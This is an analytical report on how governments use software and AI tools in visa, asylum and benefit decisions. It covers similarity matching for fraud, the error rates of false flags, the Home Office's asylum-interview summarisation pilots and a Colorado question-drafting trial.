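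The agency could correct the totals if it knew what share of ineligible applicants each type of review finds, because 40 divided by 0.8 and 15 divided by 0.3 both equal 50. It can find out by reviewing a random sample of Group B intensively. In a sample of 200, light review would find about 3 ineligible applicants and intensive review about 8. These counts would vary by chance, so the agency would need to repeat the exercise or use a larger sample.

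The charity identified a real weakness in this kind of system, but nobody has published the figures needed to measure its effect on the UK tool's visa decisions. Bolt reported that the Home Office regularly updated the tool with data on known immigration abuses, including breaches of visa conditions after entry. Such breaches are better evidence of risk than refusals, because they don't depend directly on an officer's opinion of the application. But the Home Office could observe breaches only among people it had admitted, and it would detect more of them wherever it looked harder.

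### Routing by complexity

The Home Office replaced the risk ratings with a measure of how difficult an application would be to decide. Neal (2023), in *An inspection of visit visa operations*, described the new system when he was chief inspector. At first, staff checked each application form by hand against four criteria:

- The applicant had visited the UK or Ireland, or lived in the Schengen area or European Economic Area, within the past five years.
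- The trip would cost the applicant no more than 10% of her stated annual income.
- She or her financial sponsor had been employed or self-employed for the past two years.
- She intended to stay for less than a month.

An application that met at least three criteria was "non-complex" and went to a junior officer, while the rest were "complex" and went to a more senior one. A nurse with a steady job who wanted to spend six weeks with her sister on her first trip abroad could meet only two, so a more senior officer would decide her case.

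This is probably a better message to give an officer than "high risk", because a complicated application may be genuine. But the criteria aren't neutral, because people from poorer countries are less likely to have travelled and the same airfare takes a larger share of their income. In October 2021, the Home Office also reintroduced an explicit list of nationalities whose applications could receive more rigorous checks, under a minister's authorisation. The following month it introduced a database that partly automated the sorting.

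Neal's findings were fairly favourable. The system appeared to identify complexity accurately, and officers generally decided applications on their individual merits. But complex applications took longer, and managers did too little to check whether the routing worked. The system was still in use during his inspection in January 2023. The Home Office called it "interim" but had not explained how long it would last or what would replace it.

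Canada has gone further in letting software reduce scrutiny. Its immigration department began using a model in 2018 to sort visitor visa applications from China and India, and in 2022 extended the approach to those from every other country. The department developed the sorting rules partly from officers' past decisions. For the most straightforward applications, the system automatically approves *eligibility*, which includes whether the person is likely to leave at the end of the visit. An officer then checks only *admissibility*, which includes criminal convictions and security. Officers assess both in all other cases. The system still appears to be in use.

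The department emphasises that the system never refuses an application or recommends a refusal. As with Quick Disability Determinations, this protects applicants from the most serious kind of error. But an officer gives final approval to people whose eligibility no human has assessed, so it is difficult to describe the system as advisory. Applicants outside the straightforward group still get a full human decision, though they may wait longer for it. If officers' past decisions were unduly harsh towards some groups, the rules will probably send more of those people to the slower route. Once the software approves the easiest applications, the department also no longer has independent decisions on them to test the rules against, unless it sends officers a random sample.

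### Fraud screening and prediction at USCIS

Public accounts differ on whether USCIS software recommends outcomes. *Automating Deportation* (Mao, Shah and colleagues, 2024), an advocacy report, says that a USCIS model called "Predicted to Naturalize" recommends decisions on citizenship applications. According to DHS, the model predicted when permanent residents would become eligible to apply and tried to find their current addresses so that the agency could write to them. DHS also says that it ended the project before anyone used it operationally, which would mean that the model never showed officers anything.

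The DHS account is more specific and fits the model's name at least as well. But the department's inventory of AI systems is incomplete. Mao and colleagues found that USCIS entries disappeared in 2023 and came back, without explanation, after a researcher asked about them. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported that another DHS agency had used a translation tool in immigration interviews for about a year before the inventory listed it as deployed.

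USCIS uses software to decide which cases to investigate for fraud. Its ATLAS system screens people when they file an application or give fingerprints, and when new adverse information about them appears in a DHS database. USCIS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Fraud Detection and National Security Data System* (2016) describes the procedure. ATLAS compares the information with predefined rules and can, for example, detect that one person has applied under several names. When it finds a match, it notifies a specially trained fraud officer, known as a Gatekeeper, who checks whether the match is valid and either closes the notification or passes it on for further action. Investigators may then interview the applicant, visit an address or search social media, and their findings inform the decision on the application.

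Under this procedure, a match should lead to a search for evidence, not count as evidence itself. USCIS says it does not consider the notification derogatory, and the Gatekeeper can remove false positives before they affect anyone. But people whom ATLAS doesn't flag are less likely to be investigated. If USCIS bases new rules on the fraud investigators find, it risks making the same error as the agency with Groups A and B.

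It is less clear whether AI now ranks these investigations. USCIS replaced the case-management system in June 2023, and FedScoop reported that the new version "may now" use AI to prioritise cases. But the DHS entry listed this as a possible future use and placed the project at its earliest stage. An archived copy from January 2025 still had that wording, so it does not show that officers were receiving AI rankings.

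There is a good case for some automated screening. Gambler (2026), in *U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services*, told a Senate subcommittee about fraud in programmes that let people enter the United States temporarily if a supporter there promised to help them financially. USCIS reviewers had generally accepted fraudulent supporter applications because they could not check the identities of many US citizens. When fraud specialists analysed 2.6 million applications, they found Social Security numbers that people had used hundreds of times, and Elvis Presley's number on several applications. A simple program can easily find repeated numbers that a reviewer reading one application at a time is unlikely to notice.

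That evidence supports checking identities, though, and doesn't show how well ATLAS or any risk ranking performs. Gambler, a GAO official, testified that her office had advised USCIS in September 2022 to evaluate whether its antifraud work was effective. By February 2026 the agency still had no process for such evaluations and was revising its plans, with completion due by September. To learn how much fraud its rules miss, USCIS would need to investigate a random sample of the applications that ATLAS did not flag.

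## Tools that find similar texts and similar cases

Written accounts are harder to compare than Social Security numbers. Two asylum seekers may describe the same raid differently, or use nearly the same words for separate raids. The software therefore has to score how similar two texts are, and its designers must choose the minimum score for flagging a pair.

### How software measures similarity

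One common method counts shared wording. These two sentences come from imaginary asylum statements:

- The soldiers came to our house at night and took my brother.
- The soldiers came to our house at dawn and took my father.

The program cuts each sentence into overlapping sequences of three words ("the soldiers came", "soldiers came to" and so on), which gives ten sequences for each. The *Jaccard similarity* is the number of sequences that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either:

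J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Together, the sentences contain 14 different sequences and share six of them, so their similarity is 6/14, or 0.43. Identical texts score 1, and texts with no sequence in common score 0.

This method does not detect paraphrases. "Troops entered our home after dark and seized my brother" could describe the same event as the first sentence, but the two share no three-word sequence, so they score 0.

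Another method uses a language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, in such a way that sentences with similar meanings usually get similar lists. The program then calculates the *cosine similarity* of two lists, u and v:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (√Σ uᵢ² × √Σ vᵢ²)

The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two lists, each treated as an arrow. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the model represents the first sentence as (3, 2, 1), the second as (3, 1, 2) and the paraphrase as (2, 2, 1). The first two sentences score 13/14, or 0.93. The first sentence and the paraphrase score 11/(√14 × 3), or 0.98.

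| Compared with the first sentence | Jaccard | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Almost the same words, different time and victim | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| Different words, same event | 0 | 0.98 |

The two measures rank the pairs in opposite orders, and the threshold determines which pairs an officer sees. A Jaccard threshold of 0.4 would flag the near-copy, while 0.5 would flag neither pair. A cosine threshold of 0.95 would flag only the paraphrase, while 0.9 would flag both pairs. In general, a lower threshold catches more copying but also flags more coincidental similarities.

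The length of the text matters too. If two 2,000-word statements share only one 100-word paragraph, their Jaccard similarity is about 0.025, so a tool that compares whole statements would probably miss the shared paragraph. Comparing them sentence by sentence would find it, but also every stock phrase that applicants happen to share.

### What USCIS compares

People who are in the United States and not already in deportation proceedings can apply to USCIS for asylum. The application form includes a written account of the harm they suffered or fear. According to the DHS inventory, a tool called Asylum Text Analytics scans these accounts for "common language patterns" to identify "plagiarism-based fraud". The inventory lists the tool as operational and says it uses language processing, machine learning, clustering and "data graphing", which probably means linking each account to the ones it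 resembles.

The entry doesn't name a similarity measure, so it's unclear whether Asylum Text Analytics uses either of the formulas above. It gives no threshold or accuracy rate. It also conflates matching wording with fraud. Software can detect a match, but calling it fraud is a conclusion about why the wording matches.

According to Alma, a later inventory lists a "Sentence Similarity Model". The directorate responsible for asylum and refugee cases uses it to find similar language across applications. The model may be a successor to Asylum Text Analytics or part of the same system. Alma says the model makes no determinations and highlights patterns that officers may review "during adjudications or investigations". That suggests a match could reach either the asylum officer deciding the case or a fraud investigator, but the DHS entry for Asylum Text Analytics doesn't identify who receives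 that tool's matches.

DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the USCIS Asylum Division* (2017) says that staff or automated processes may refer information to the fraud directorate, but it never mentions Asylum Text Analytics. It answers "No" to a question about whether the division used technology to search for predictive patterns or anomalies. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the USCIS Asylum Division* (2018) doesn't mention the tool either, and reports no change in how the division used information. The tool may have been introduced later, but these documents don't show that anyone wrote rules with it in mind.

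The general procedure allows officers to question a match. They interview applicants before deciding, and each case record is subject to supervisory or quality review. If information from a commercial database contradicts an applicant, the officer must tell her about the contradiction and let her explain it. If that information affects the decision, the officer must also put a printed copy in her file. The 2017 assessment contains no equivalent rule for matching text.

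An applicant whose statement resembles a stranger's has at least as much need to explain herself, but would find it harder. Officers generally can't disclose the contents of an asylum application to third parties. An officer could read her the matching passages from her own statement, but probably couldn't show her the other person's statement or say who wrote it.

Some critics think the tools already have much more influence than DHS describes. Mao and colleagues cite Asylum Text Analytics as an example of AI that helps USCIS make "automated decisions". Frankel (2026), in a law review article, says that USCIS uses AI tools to increase the number of asylum applications it labels frivolous, a finding that makes applicants lose other rights as well as asylum. Neither claim is supported by the published descriptions, in which officers make the decisions. But the descriptions are not detailed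 enough to rule out that officers treat a match as close to proof. Testing Frankel's claim would require USCIS to publish how many frivolous findings began with a match, and how many frivolous findings it made before it had the software.

How an officer uses a tool also affects whether federal policy classes it as "high impact". Nextgov reports that the White House budget office applies that label to AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights. A match would meet that definition if an officer relied on it to refuse asylum, but might not if it only prompted an interview question.

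### The lawsuit over the records

The advocacy group Refugees International asked USCIS for records about Asylum Text Analytics in December 2022, according to its *Harvard Law Clinic and Jenner & Block LLP Sue for Information*. The group wanted to know how the agency had trained the tool to detect fraud, how officers used its reports, and how it affected different applicants, especially those who had no lawyer and did not speak English. The group says USCIS has not indicated which applications the tool screened.

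Refugees International sued for the records in federal court in Washington on 20 December 2024, accusing the agency of stonewalling for nearly two years (Eakin, 2024, *USCIS Pressed To Unveil How It Uses AI In Asylum Cases*). The same month, Rep. Grijalva's office (2024) asked in a congressional letter how the tool dealt with bias when analysing accounts by non-native English speakers.

The case went to Judge Ana C. Reyes. Law360's case page, *Refugees International v. United States Citizenship and Immigration Services* (2024), lists no news coverage after the day of filing, so it is unclear whether USCIS has released any of the records. The lawsuit concerns only disclosure, so a victory for Refugees International could show how officers use the tool but would not decide whether that use is lawful.

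### Why two statements might match

Suppose one paragraph of a woman's asylum statement also appears, almost word for word, in eleven other people's statements. The match has several possible explanations, and an officer would investigate each differently.

| Possible explanation | What an officer could check |
|---|---|
| Someone sold all twelve applicants an invented story | Whether each can answer questions that the statement doesn't cover |
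| One lawyer or form preparer reused a paragraph | Who prepared the forms, and whether the paragraph describes the country or the applicant's own life |
| One interpreter put different accounts into the same English phrases | Who interpreted, and how she tells the story through someone else |
| The applicants followed a sample from a website or workshop | Whether the sample exists, and what she added to it |
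| All twelve fled the same attack | News reports, dates and home towns |

Innocent matches may be common among people without lawyers. Refugees International points out that applicants must file in English, and a common language pattern may come from someone without a lawyer doing their best in a foreign language. A person with only a few hundred words of English has fewer ways to describe an arrest, so their account may resemble other people's.

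A similarity score doesn't show why two texts are alike, because the program calculates it from the texts alone and the reason depends on facts outside them. Raising the threshold removes many chance resemblances, but a lawyer's standard paragraph about conditions in a country may still match perfectly, while someone who buys a false story may change enough details to fall below the threshold.

The method Social Security used to estimate the odds of an award leads to the same conclusion. If fraudulent copies and reused templates are equally likely to score 0.95, that score multiplies the odds of fraud by 1, so it doesn't help tell them apart.

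Both measures are also symmetrical, so comparing A with B gives the same result as comparing B with A. If someone steals a real refugee's account and sells it to eleven people, the tool will flag her along with the buyers. Filing dates may help identify the original account, but the person who lived through the events isn't always the first to apply.

USCIS has some of the information it would need to investigate. According to the 2017 assessment, the agency's asylum case system linked each application to a code for the applicant's lawyer, and the division might also collect the names of preparers and interpreters. Analysts could add these names to a match before sending it to an officer. A shared preparer would still be ambiguous, because a lawyer may be honestly reusing a paragraph or selling the same story to every client.

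The interview is probably the best place to find out. Someone who was there can often describe things that no written statement mentions, although trauma can make even a truthful account patchy. But an officer who sees the match beforehand may begin the interview suspicious. The officer may also give the match more weight if it fits an existing belief about applicants from that country, a tendency known as selective adherence.

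### How many matches would be fraudulent

As with the rare medical reports in disability files, the share of flags that are correct depends on how common fraudulent copies are. Suppose that USCIS screens 100,000 statements, of which 1,000 are fraudulent copies, and that the tool catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. These numbers are invented because USCIS has published no real ones.

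| | Fraudulent copies | Other statements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 1,980 | 2,880 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 97,020 | 97,120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 2,880 flags (31%) are correct, so an officer who treated every flag as proof would wrongly accuse 1,980 people. Ignoring the flags would also be a mistake, because a flagged statement is about 31 times as likely to be a fraudulent copy as one chosen at random. A flag is therefore a good reason to ask the applicant questions, but it is too unreliable to justify refusing asylum.

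A stricter threshold might catch 70% of the copies and wrongly flag only 0.5% of the other statements. The tool would then raise 700 true flags and 495 false ones, so 59% of its flags would be correct. But it would miss 300 copies instead of 100. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm a false flag does, and therefore on what officers do with it.

A tool can wrongly flag 2% of applicants even if its individual comparisons are almost always right. The 100,000 statements form about five billion pairs. If one innocent pair in five million passes the threshold by coincidence, the tool will produce about 1,000 false matches, flagging up to 2,000 people. With 200,000 statements, there would be about 20 billion pairs and 4,000 false matches, flagging up to 8,000 people, or 4% of applicants. The share of applicants wrongly flagged would therefore rise as the archive grew, even if each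 comparison remained as accurate as before.

The value of a flag also depends on who receives it. Suppose a fraud investigator already suspects a preparer who filed 1,000 statements, 300 of them fraudulent copies. At the original error rates, the tool would correctly flag 270 and wrongly flag 14, so 95% of its flags would be right. But the preparer's honest clients probably share standard paragraphs too. If that raised the wrong-flag rate among them from 2% to 30%, the tool would wrongly flag 210 statements, and only 56% of its flags would be right. The investigator could learn very little about this group from an average error rate for the whole programme.

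### Grouping similar appeals at Social Security

Glaze and colleagues describe a prototype at the US Social Security Administration that grouped similar disability appeals so that staff could work on them together. If five appeals raise the same question about how to treat a doctor's opinion, someone who handles them in succession can look up the rules once, but might have to look them up five times if the appeals came weeks apart.

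The software compared structured case data, including data from hearing offices and the answers that appeals staff had recorded in their electronic questionnaire. Members of the Appeals Council worked with data scientists to sort pending cases into small batches without anyone having to read the files first.

The agency has interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act, the main federal law on how agencies make decisions, as ruling out specialised units that process cases by type. It therefore couldn't send every appeal about medical opinions to a team of experts on them. Cases stayed with the employees who would have handled them anyway, and only the order of work changed, so employees could specialise only while working through a batch of similar cases.

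A wrong match does much less harm here than in asylum, because nobody accuses the claimant of anything as a result. If the software puts an appeal about past work into a batch about medical opinions, the employee should notice while reading it, and will lose some of the time that batching was supposed to save. The greater risk is that the employee won't notice, because four similar cases have led them to expect the same of the fifth, much as one asylum case could affect a judge's decision on the next.

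Glaze and colleagues report that the project "appeared to reduce processing time" and the need to redo erroneous cases. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. They give no figures and describe no comparison group. They also say that the project ran only for a limited time, but don't explain why it ended.

Other changes at the appeals office could have produced the same improvement. Output there rose from 94 cases per staff member in fiscal year 2009 to 161 in fiscal year 2017, after managers set numerical performance standards, reorganised the flow of cases and cut the time trainees needed to become fully productive from 18 months to five. Glaze and colleagues don't say when the batching project took place. If it was during those years, some of that progress would look like an effect of batching in a simple before-and-after comparison.

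## Tools that summarise, search and draft

Labels, rankings and matches direct an officer to documents that people wrote, whereas a generated summary is a new document that the officer may read instead of part of the original. An officer who can't find a birth certificate knows that something is missing, but a summary can omit an important fact and still look complete.

### What a summary leaves out

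Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. To summarise an asylum interview, the software gives the model the transcript and a *prompt*, a set of instructions that might ask for one page on what the applicant fears and why. Predicting text this way does not guarantee that each sentence of the summary matches the transcript, so the model can invent or alter facts. A one-page summary also leaves out most of a long interview, even if everything in it is accurate.

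Suppose an applicant tells her interviewer that police held her for three days after a protest and let her go without charge. Forty pages later in the transcript, answering a question about her family, she mentions that officers came to her mother's house the following month and asked where she was. The tool's summary says only: "Police detained the applicant for three days after a protest and released her without charge." That is accurate, but it leaves out the later visit. The officer has to decide whether she would be in danger if she went home, and anyone reading only the summary would think the police had lost interest in her.

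A wrong fact in a summary is easier to catch than an omission. If the summary wrongly gave the detention as two weeks, the officer could look up the passage about the applicant's arrest and correct it, and a page reference would make this quicker. But if the summary doesn't mention a visit, it has no page reference for it either, and the officer has to read the transcript to find it.

Officers' own notes also leave things out, but an officer who took notes at the interview chose what to omit after hearing it, and might remember the visit when it became relevant.

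Language models may be especially likely to miss material that requires judgement. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) used language models to track families' progress from the case notes of a Canadian child welfare agency. The models could signal progress towards set goals but failed to detect the kinds of case that needed a social worker's discretionary judgement. Child protection isn't benefit adjudication, and these models were tracking goals rather than summarising interviews, so the finding is only a reason to test for the same weakness in asylum work.

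### The Home Office pilots

The UK Home Office uses two generative tools in asylum cases. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search is a chat interface that answers questions about conditions in an applicant's country by finding and summarising the relevant parts of the department's country policy notes. The notes are condensed from longer reports, so a fact can be lost when the notes are written or when the tool summarises them. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing that calls for both tools to be suspended, says they use OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

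The Home Office ran small pilots between May and December 2024 and published the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Officers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
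| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

Summaries saved officers 23 minutes, or 32%, when reviewing a transcript, so a review must have taken about 72 minutes without a summary and about 49 with one. Policy search saved roughly 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while the officer was writing the decision.

These figures are plausible but rough. Officers logged their own cases, and the department picked the offices because they were available. The department did find that the two policy search groups had a similar mix of nationalities and types of claim, so easier cases probably do not explain the 37 minutes.

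Of the 26 users who answered a survey after the first phase, 77% said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly and 65% wanted to keep using the tool. Only 42% thought the summaries gave the right amount of information, and 23% (probably six officers) were not fully confident in their contents. The summaries had no references to the transcript because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple, and some officers said this limited the time they saved.

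Users were more confident in policy search but less keen to keep using it. Of the 39 who answered the survey, 79% were confident that the tool's answers represented the country notes accurately and 5% were not, but only 54% said they would continue using it. Users also reported that the tool gave sufficient information and references for 82% of queries. That figure is weak evidence about omissions, since a user who never saw a passage wouldn't know it was missing.

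Specialists checked every interview summary before an officer saw it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and officers handled those cases in the usual way. The pilot therefore tested only summaries that had passed this check, and some officers still lacked full confidence in them. The 23 minutes don't include the time specialists spent checking.

### Did the pilots affect decisions?

The Home Office concluded that neither tool had affected the quality of decisions. Reviewers examined a "dip sample" of decisions and upheld a similar proportion whether or not the officer had used a tool. In the summary pilot, none of the reasons they gave for faulting a decision concerned the tool.

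This is better than no check, but the department didn't publish the size of the sample or the proportions. Even a review of every logged case would have been too small to rule out moderate harm. If reviewers normally uphold 80% of decisions, the margin of error on the difference in that rate between groups of 334 and 95 cases is about 9 percentage points. The pilot could easily have missed a fall from 80% to 75%, which would mean 50 more faulty decisions in every 1,000.

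The evidence on over-reliance is weaker still. The department interviewed 11 officers who had used the summaries, and none felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions or could. But an officer who doesn't know about the police visit can't report that leaving it out of the summary affected the decision. The department could have given officers some summaries with a known omission and counted how many officers noticed it, but the evaluation describes no such test.

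Ministers say that officers must still read all the evidence, but the tool saved the 23 minutes by reducing the time they spent reviewing transcripts. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. This slightly overstates the case. The department designed the tool partly to help officers return to cases they already knew, and users described the summary as a refresher. An officer who has read the transcript once could save 23 minutes by not rereading it, and people also read faster when they know the outline of a story. But an officer may notice the visit to the mother's house only on a second reading, and the evaluation doesn't show whether the tool cut first readings or later ones.

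### After the rollout

All asylum officers in the UK have had the policy search tool since July 2025. The Home Office planned to introduce the summary tool everywhere in January 2026, according to *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a paper by Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that opposes both tools. The summary tool went into operation on 27 April.

Norris (2026), the minister then responsible, described the safeguards in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament. Officers must read everything specific to the claimant before deciding, and routine quality checks cover whether they considered all the documents. Specialists were still testing the policy search tool, and officers could report its errors to a dedicated inbox. The department was setting up similar monitoring for the summaries.

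Alsherif and Deen object that officers don't have to check the tools' output against the source. Both accounts can be true, because an officer can read a whole transcript without comparing it with the summary. If officers read the whole transcript carefully, an omission will probably do little harm. But then the main safeguard is thorough reading, and the tool is useful mainly because it shortens the reading.

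Specialists no longer screen every summary. They checked 203 between April and July 2026, and 22% failed, according to *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, a report by the immigration news service EIN. Of the 56 that went to a second review, 30 failed there too.

Illingworth gives counts from the department's replies to freedom of information requests. At the first review, 139 summaries passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 of the 203 in the sample unexplained. Every summary that fails goes to a second review, along with any other that a specialist has flagged. Thirty summaries, 15% of the sample, failed the second review. At least 15 of the 45 initial failures therefore seem not to have failed again, and specialists apparently disagree about what makes a summary unacceptable.

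Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* describes the error rate as higher than in the pilot. The later rates of 22% and 15% are well above the pilot's 9%, but the specialists applied a different test after the rollout. In the pilot, they removed summaries that were inaccurate or had missing information. After the rollout, they scored summaries on five criteria, and a summary failed if it was not useful for getting to know the case or scored 2 or below for factual consistency. They recorded omitted important facts under a third criterion, relevance, and a low relevance score could not fail a summary by itself. The summary that left out the police visit might therefore have passed. On the other hand, some of the summaries that failed may have been unhelpful without being misleading.

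The group also complains that specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries, a figure estimated from the department's average caseload because the Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. The small percentage matters less than it seems. If specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, they can estimate the failure rate to within about 6 percentage points, however many the tool produced.

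During the pilot, specialists removed the faulty summaries they found, but now they measure faults in a sample instead. At a failure rate of 15%, officers would receive 150 faulty summaries in every 1,000 with no warning. They seem to report few of them. Specialists found at least 30 faulty summaries among 203, while the inbox received seven reports in four months from everyone using the tool. Whether officers missed the other faults or were too busy to report them, the inbox is a poor guide to how often the summaries are wrong.

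Monitoring of the policy search tool is weaker. In August 2026 Norris's successor, Anna Turley, confirmed that testing had stopped, and EIN reports that the tool has no equivalent ongoing quality check.

Applicants are in the best position to notice an omission, but the Home Office doesn't tell them that it uses AI or show them the summary. They can correct the interview record, but a woman who did so couldn't know that the officer was also reading a summary that left out the police visit.

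It is also unclear whether the tools have made the asylum system faster. Open Rights Group, which commissioned a legal opinion that found the tools probably unlawful, calculated that the department made about 42% fewer initial decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025. The average time between interview and decision rose by 29%. These figures show that saving minutes per case in a pilot needn't lead to more decisions, but not that the summaries slowed anyone down, because staffing, policy or the mix of claims could explain both changes.

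In late October 2026 the Home Office said it had committed to publishing updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The borders inspectorate had asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing its inspections for the next year. In 2025 the inspectorate had found that the effectiveness and reliability of one of the tools "were varied".

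### The Colorado trial

The best evidence on drafting tools comes from unemployment insurance in the United States. If a man who quit his job mentions in passing that he was worried about staffing and safety, the officer has to find out whether those worries are a good legal reason for leaving by writing questions to him, his employer or both. Many officers in Colorado keep their own lists of questions in spreadsheets, copy one into the case system and edit it to fit.

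The tool that Magesh and colleagues built with the state's labour department uses one model to suggest topics. The officer chooses among them and can add instructions, and a second model then drafts the questions.

The researchers trained the question-drafting model on 46,000 examples from officers whom managers considered among the most experienced. A larger model had first improved the grammar and made the questions more specific. The tool therefore reproduces these officers' judgement about what to ask, including anything they tend to overlook. Because the claims data couldn't leave the department's secure system, the researchers used small models that could run inside it, and a more powerful model might do better.

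Eight officers tested the tool on old claims in which the worker had quit. The researchers randomly assigned each officer to start with or without it, and the officers then switched every week. This is a *crossover* trial, which compares officers with themselves and so reduces the effect of differences in their skill. The researchers planned for four officers to handle each claim, two with the tool and two without, and the trial produced 788 drafts.

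Six quality reviewers and senior managers then made 1,598 comparisons, each between two questionnaires for the same claim. Each time, they chose the one they would rather send, without knowing who or what had written either.

The tool saved an average of four seconds per questionnaire, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the tool, officers finished slightly more of the easy claims very quickly, but on complicated claims the time they spent editing the draft offset the time it saved. Reviewers had no clear preference between questionnaires written with and without the tool. Officers using the tool asked an average of 4.3 questions instead of 3.8, so the people answering would have had slightly more work for no measurable gain.

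All eight officers still called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly, but only four believed that it saved them time. The software in this trial recorded how long officers took, while the Home Office relied on officers to report their own times. The tasks are too different to conclude that the British savings were not real, but a tool's popularity is not good evidence that it saves time.

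Officers submitted 22% of the model's drafts unchanged. Because the claims were old, nobody sent these drafts to a claimant or employer. Officers almost completely rewrote only 1% of drafts and edited the rest, and reviewers strongly preferred the officers' versions to the model's. Magesh and colleagues take this as evidence against both automation bias and its opposite, a refusal to use good advice.

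The editing shows that the officers were paying attention. But the 22% of drafts left unchanged could include both good drafts and poor ones that officers accepted without proper checking. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know which drafts were wrong and see how officers handled them, as is possible in experiments such as one with a food assistance chatbot. Questions are also easier to judge than an interview summary, because the officer can check them against the claim on the same screen.

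### Why the model beat the old questionnaires

The reviewers also compared drafts from the trial with the questionnaires that officers had sent when they first handled the claims.

| Comparison | Pairs | Reviewers' preference |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone or original questionnaire | 90 | Model 54%, original 31%, no preference 14% |
| Trial officer without the tool or original questionnaire | 105 | Trial officer 56%, original 26% |
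| Trial officer with the tool or without it | 750 | No clear difference |
| Trial officer with the tool or model alone | 202 | Trial officer with the tool |

The model seems to have outperformed the original questionnaires but not to have improved the work of the officers in the trial. These results are compatible because the officers also outperformed the questionnaires without the tool, so they had less room to improve.

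Magesh and colleagues suggest three reasons why these officers did so well. The department didn't choose them at random, so they may have been more skilled than average. They also had no backlog to clear, and the trial software put the relevant information in one place. People also often work more carefully when they know researchers are studying them (the Hawthorne effect). The trial can't show how much each reason mattered.

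An agency that compared only the assisted drafts with its old questionnaires would probably have found a large improvement and credited the tool. That would have been a mistake, because the officers working without the tool also improved on the old questionnaires.

The researchers expect the tool to be more useful during a surge in claims, when agencies hire inexperienced staff. This is reasonable, since the tool's unedited drafts did better than the questionnaires busy officers had sent. However, the difference is based on 90 comparisons and is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.1), although the researchers write that the model "significantly outperformed" the officers' questionnaires. A surge would also leave officers less time to edit the drafts, and their editing improved them. Only a trial under normal caseloads can show whether the tool would be more or less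 useful then than in a surge.

### Did the tool make officers more alike?

The trial produced one hopeful finding about consistency. Two officers said the tool often helped them find topics they would have missed. They asked 1.1 more questions on average when they used it, and reviewers strongly preferred the questionnaires they wrote with its help. This pair's questionnaires were worse than their colleagues' without the tool, but the gap disappeared when they used it.

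If this held more widely, claimants would depend less on which officer they got. The 96 comparisons behind the result are informative about the two officers involved, but two people are far too few to establish a wider pattern. The researchers also grouped officers by their answers to a survey taken after they had used the tool, when those whose work had improved were more likely to say that it helped. The grouping doesn't measure experience either, so it gives only indirect support to the idea that the tool helps beginners. A better test would be to recruit new officers and randomly assign the tool to some of them.

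More consistent questionnaires might not produce more consistent decisions. Nobody decided any claims in the trial, and the researchers didn't measure how many rounds of questions a case needed, how long the case took or whether anyone appealed. If the model regularly omitted a topic such as workplace safety, officers who relied on the model could become more consistent because they all failed to ask about that topic.

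### Drafting the decision itself

A draft decision contains findings about the evidence already collected. In 2024, Nevada's unemployment agency announced a plan to have a Google model draft appeal rulings from hearing transcripts, with human referees reviewing the drafts. It is unclear whether referees now use it. A referee who had conducted the hearing would have a good chance of noticing testimony missing from the draft, at least while the hearing was fresh in their memory. Someone reviewing the draft weeks later might have to reread the transcript, which would take up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

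Judges in UK immigration tribunals can use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to prepare for hearings and write decisions, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. The tribunals have a backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals. Training materials encourage judges to have the software summarise the parties' documents, build a timeline and list the issues in dispute, which it can insert into a decision template. The courts service says the tool is mainly for transcribing decisions that judges dictate and does not help to analyse or weigh evidence.

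Judges are instructed not to use the tool for analysis, and they remain solely responsible for their decisions. But this instruction is hard to follow, because deciding what the parties disagree about is already part of the analysis. If the list of issues leaves one out, the template will have no space for it, and the judge may not notice unless a lawyer raises it. Many appellants can explain their case in person, which gives the judge information that doesn't depend on the summary.

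Judges may also ask the software whether a finished decision deals with everything raised in the evidence and submissions. This could be a valuable way to catch an argument the judge has forgotten, but only if the software compares the decision with the original documents. If it uses a summary that left out the police visit to the mother's house, it will not detect that the decision leaves out the visit too.

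## What experiments show about how people use a tool's advice

Researchers can't easily tell from ordinary work whether officers catch a tool's mistakes, because nobody has marked which suggestions were wrong. The Colorado trial had this problem too. Experimenters can avoid it by choosing the advice themselves and randomly assigning who sees it.

### Four responses to the same suggestion

Suppose a tool suggests that a warehouse worker with a bad knee can stand for six hours a day, but a physiotherapist's note in her file gives a limit of ten minutes. An officer who reads the note and still accepts the tool's suggestion is showing automation bias. Without the note, accepting it might be just as wrong, but it wouldn't be automation bias, because the officer would have had no sign of the error.

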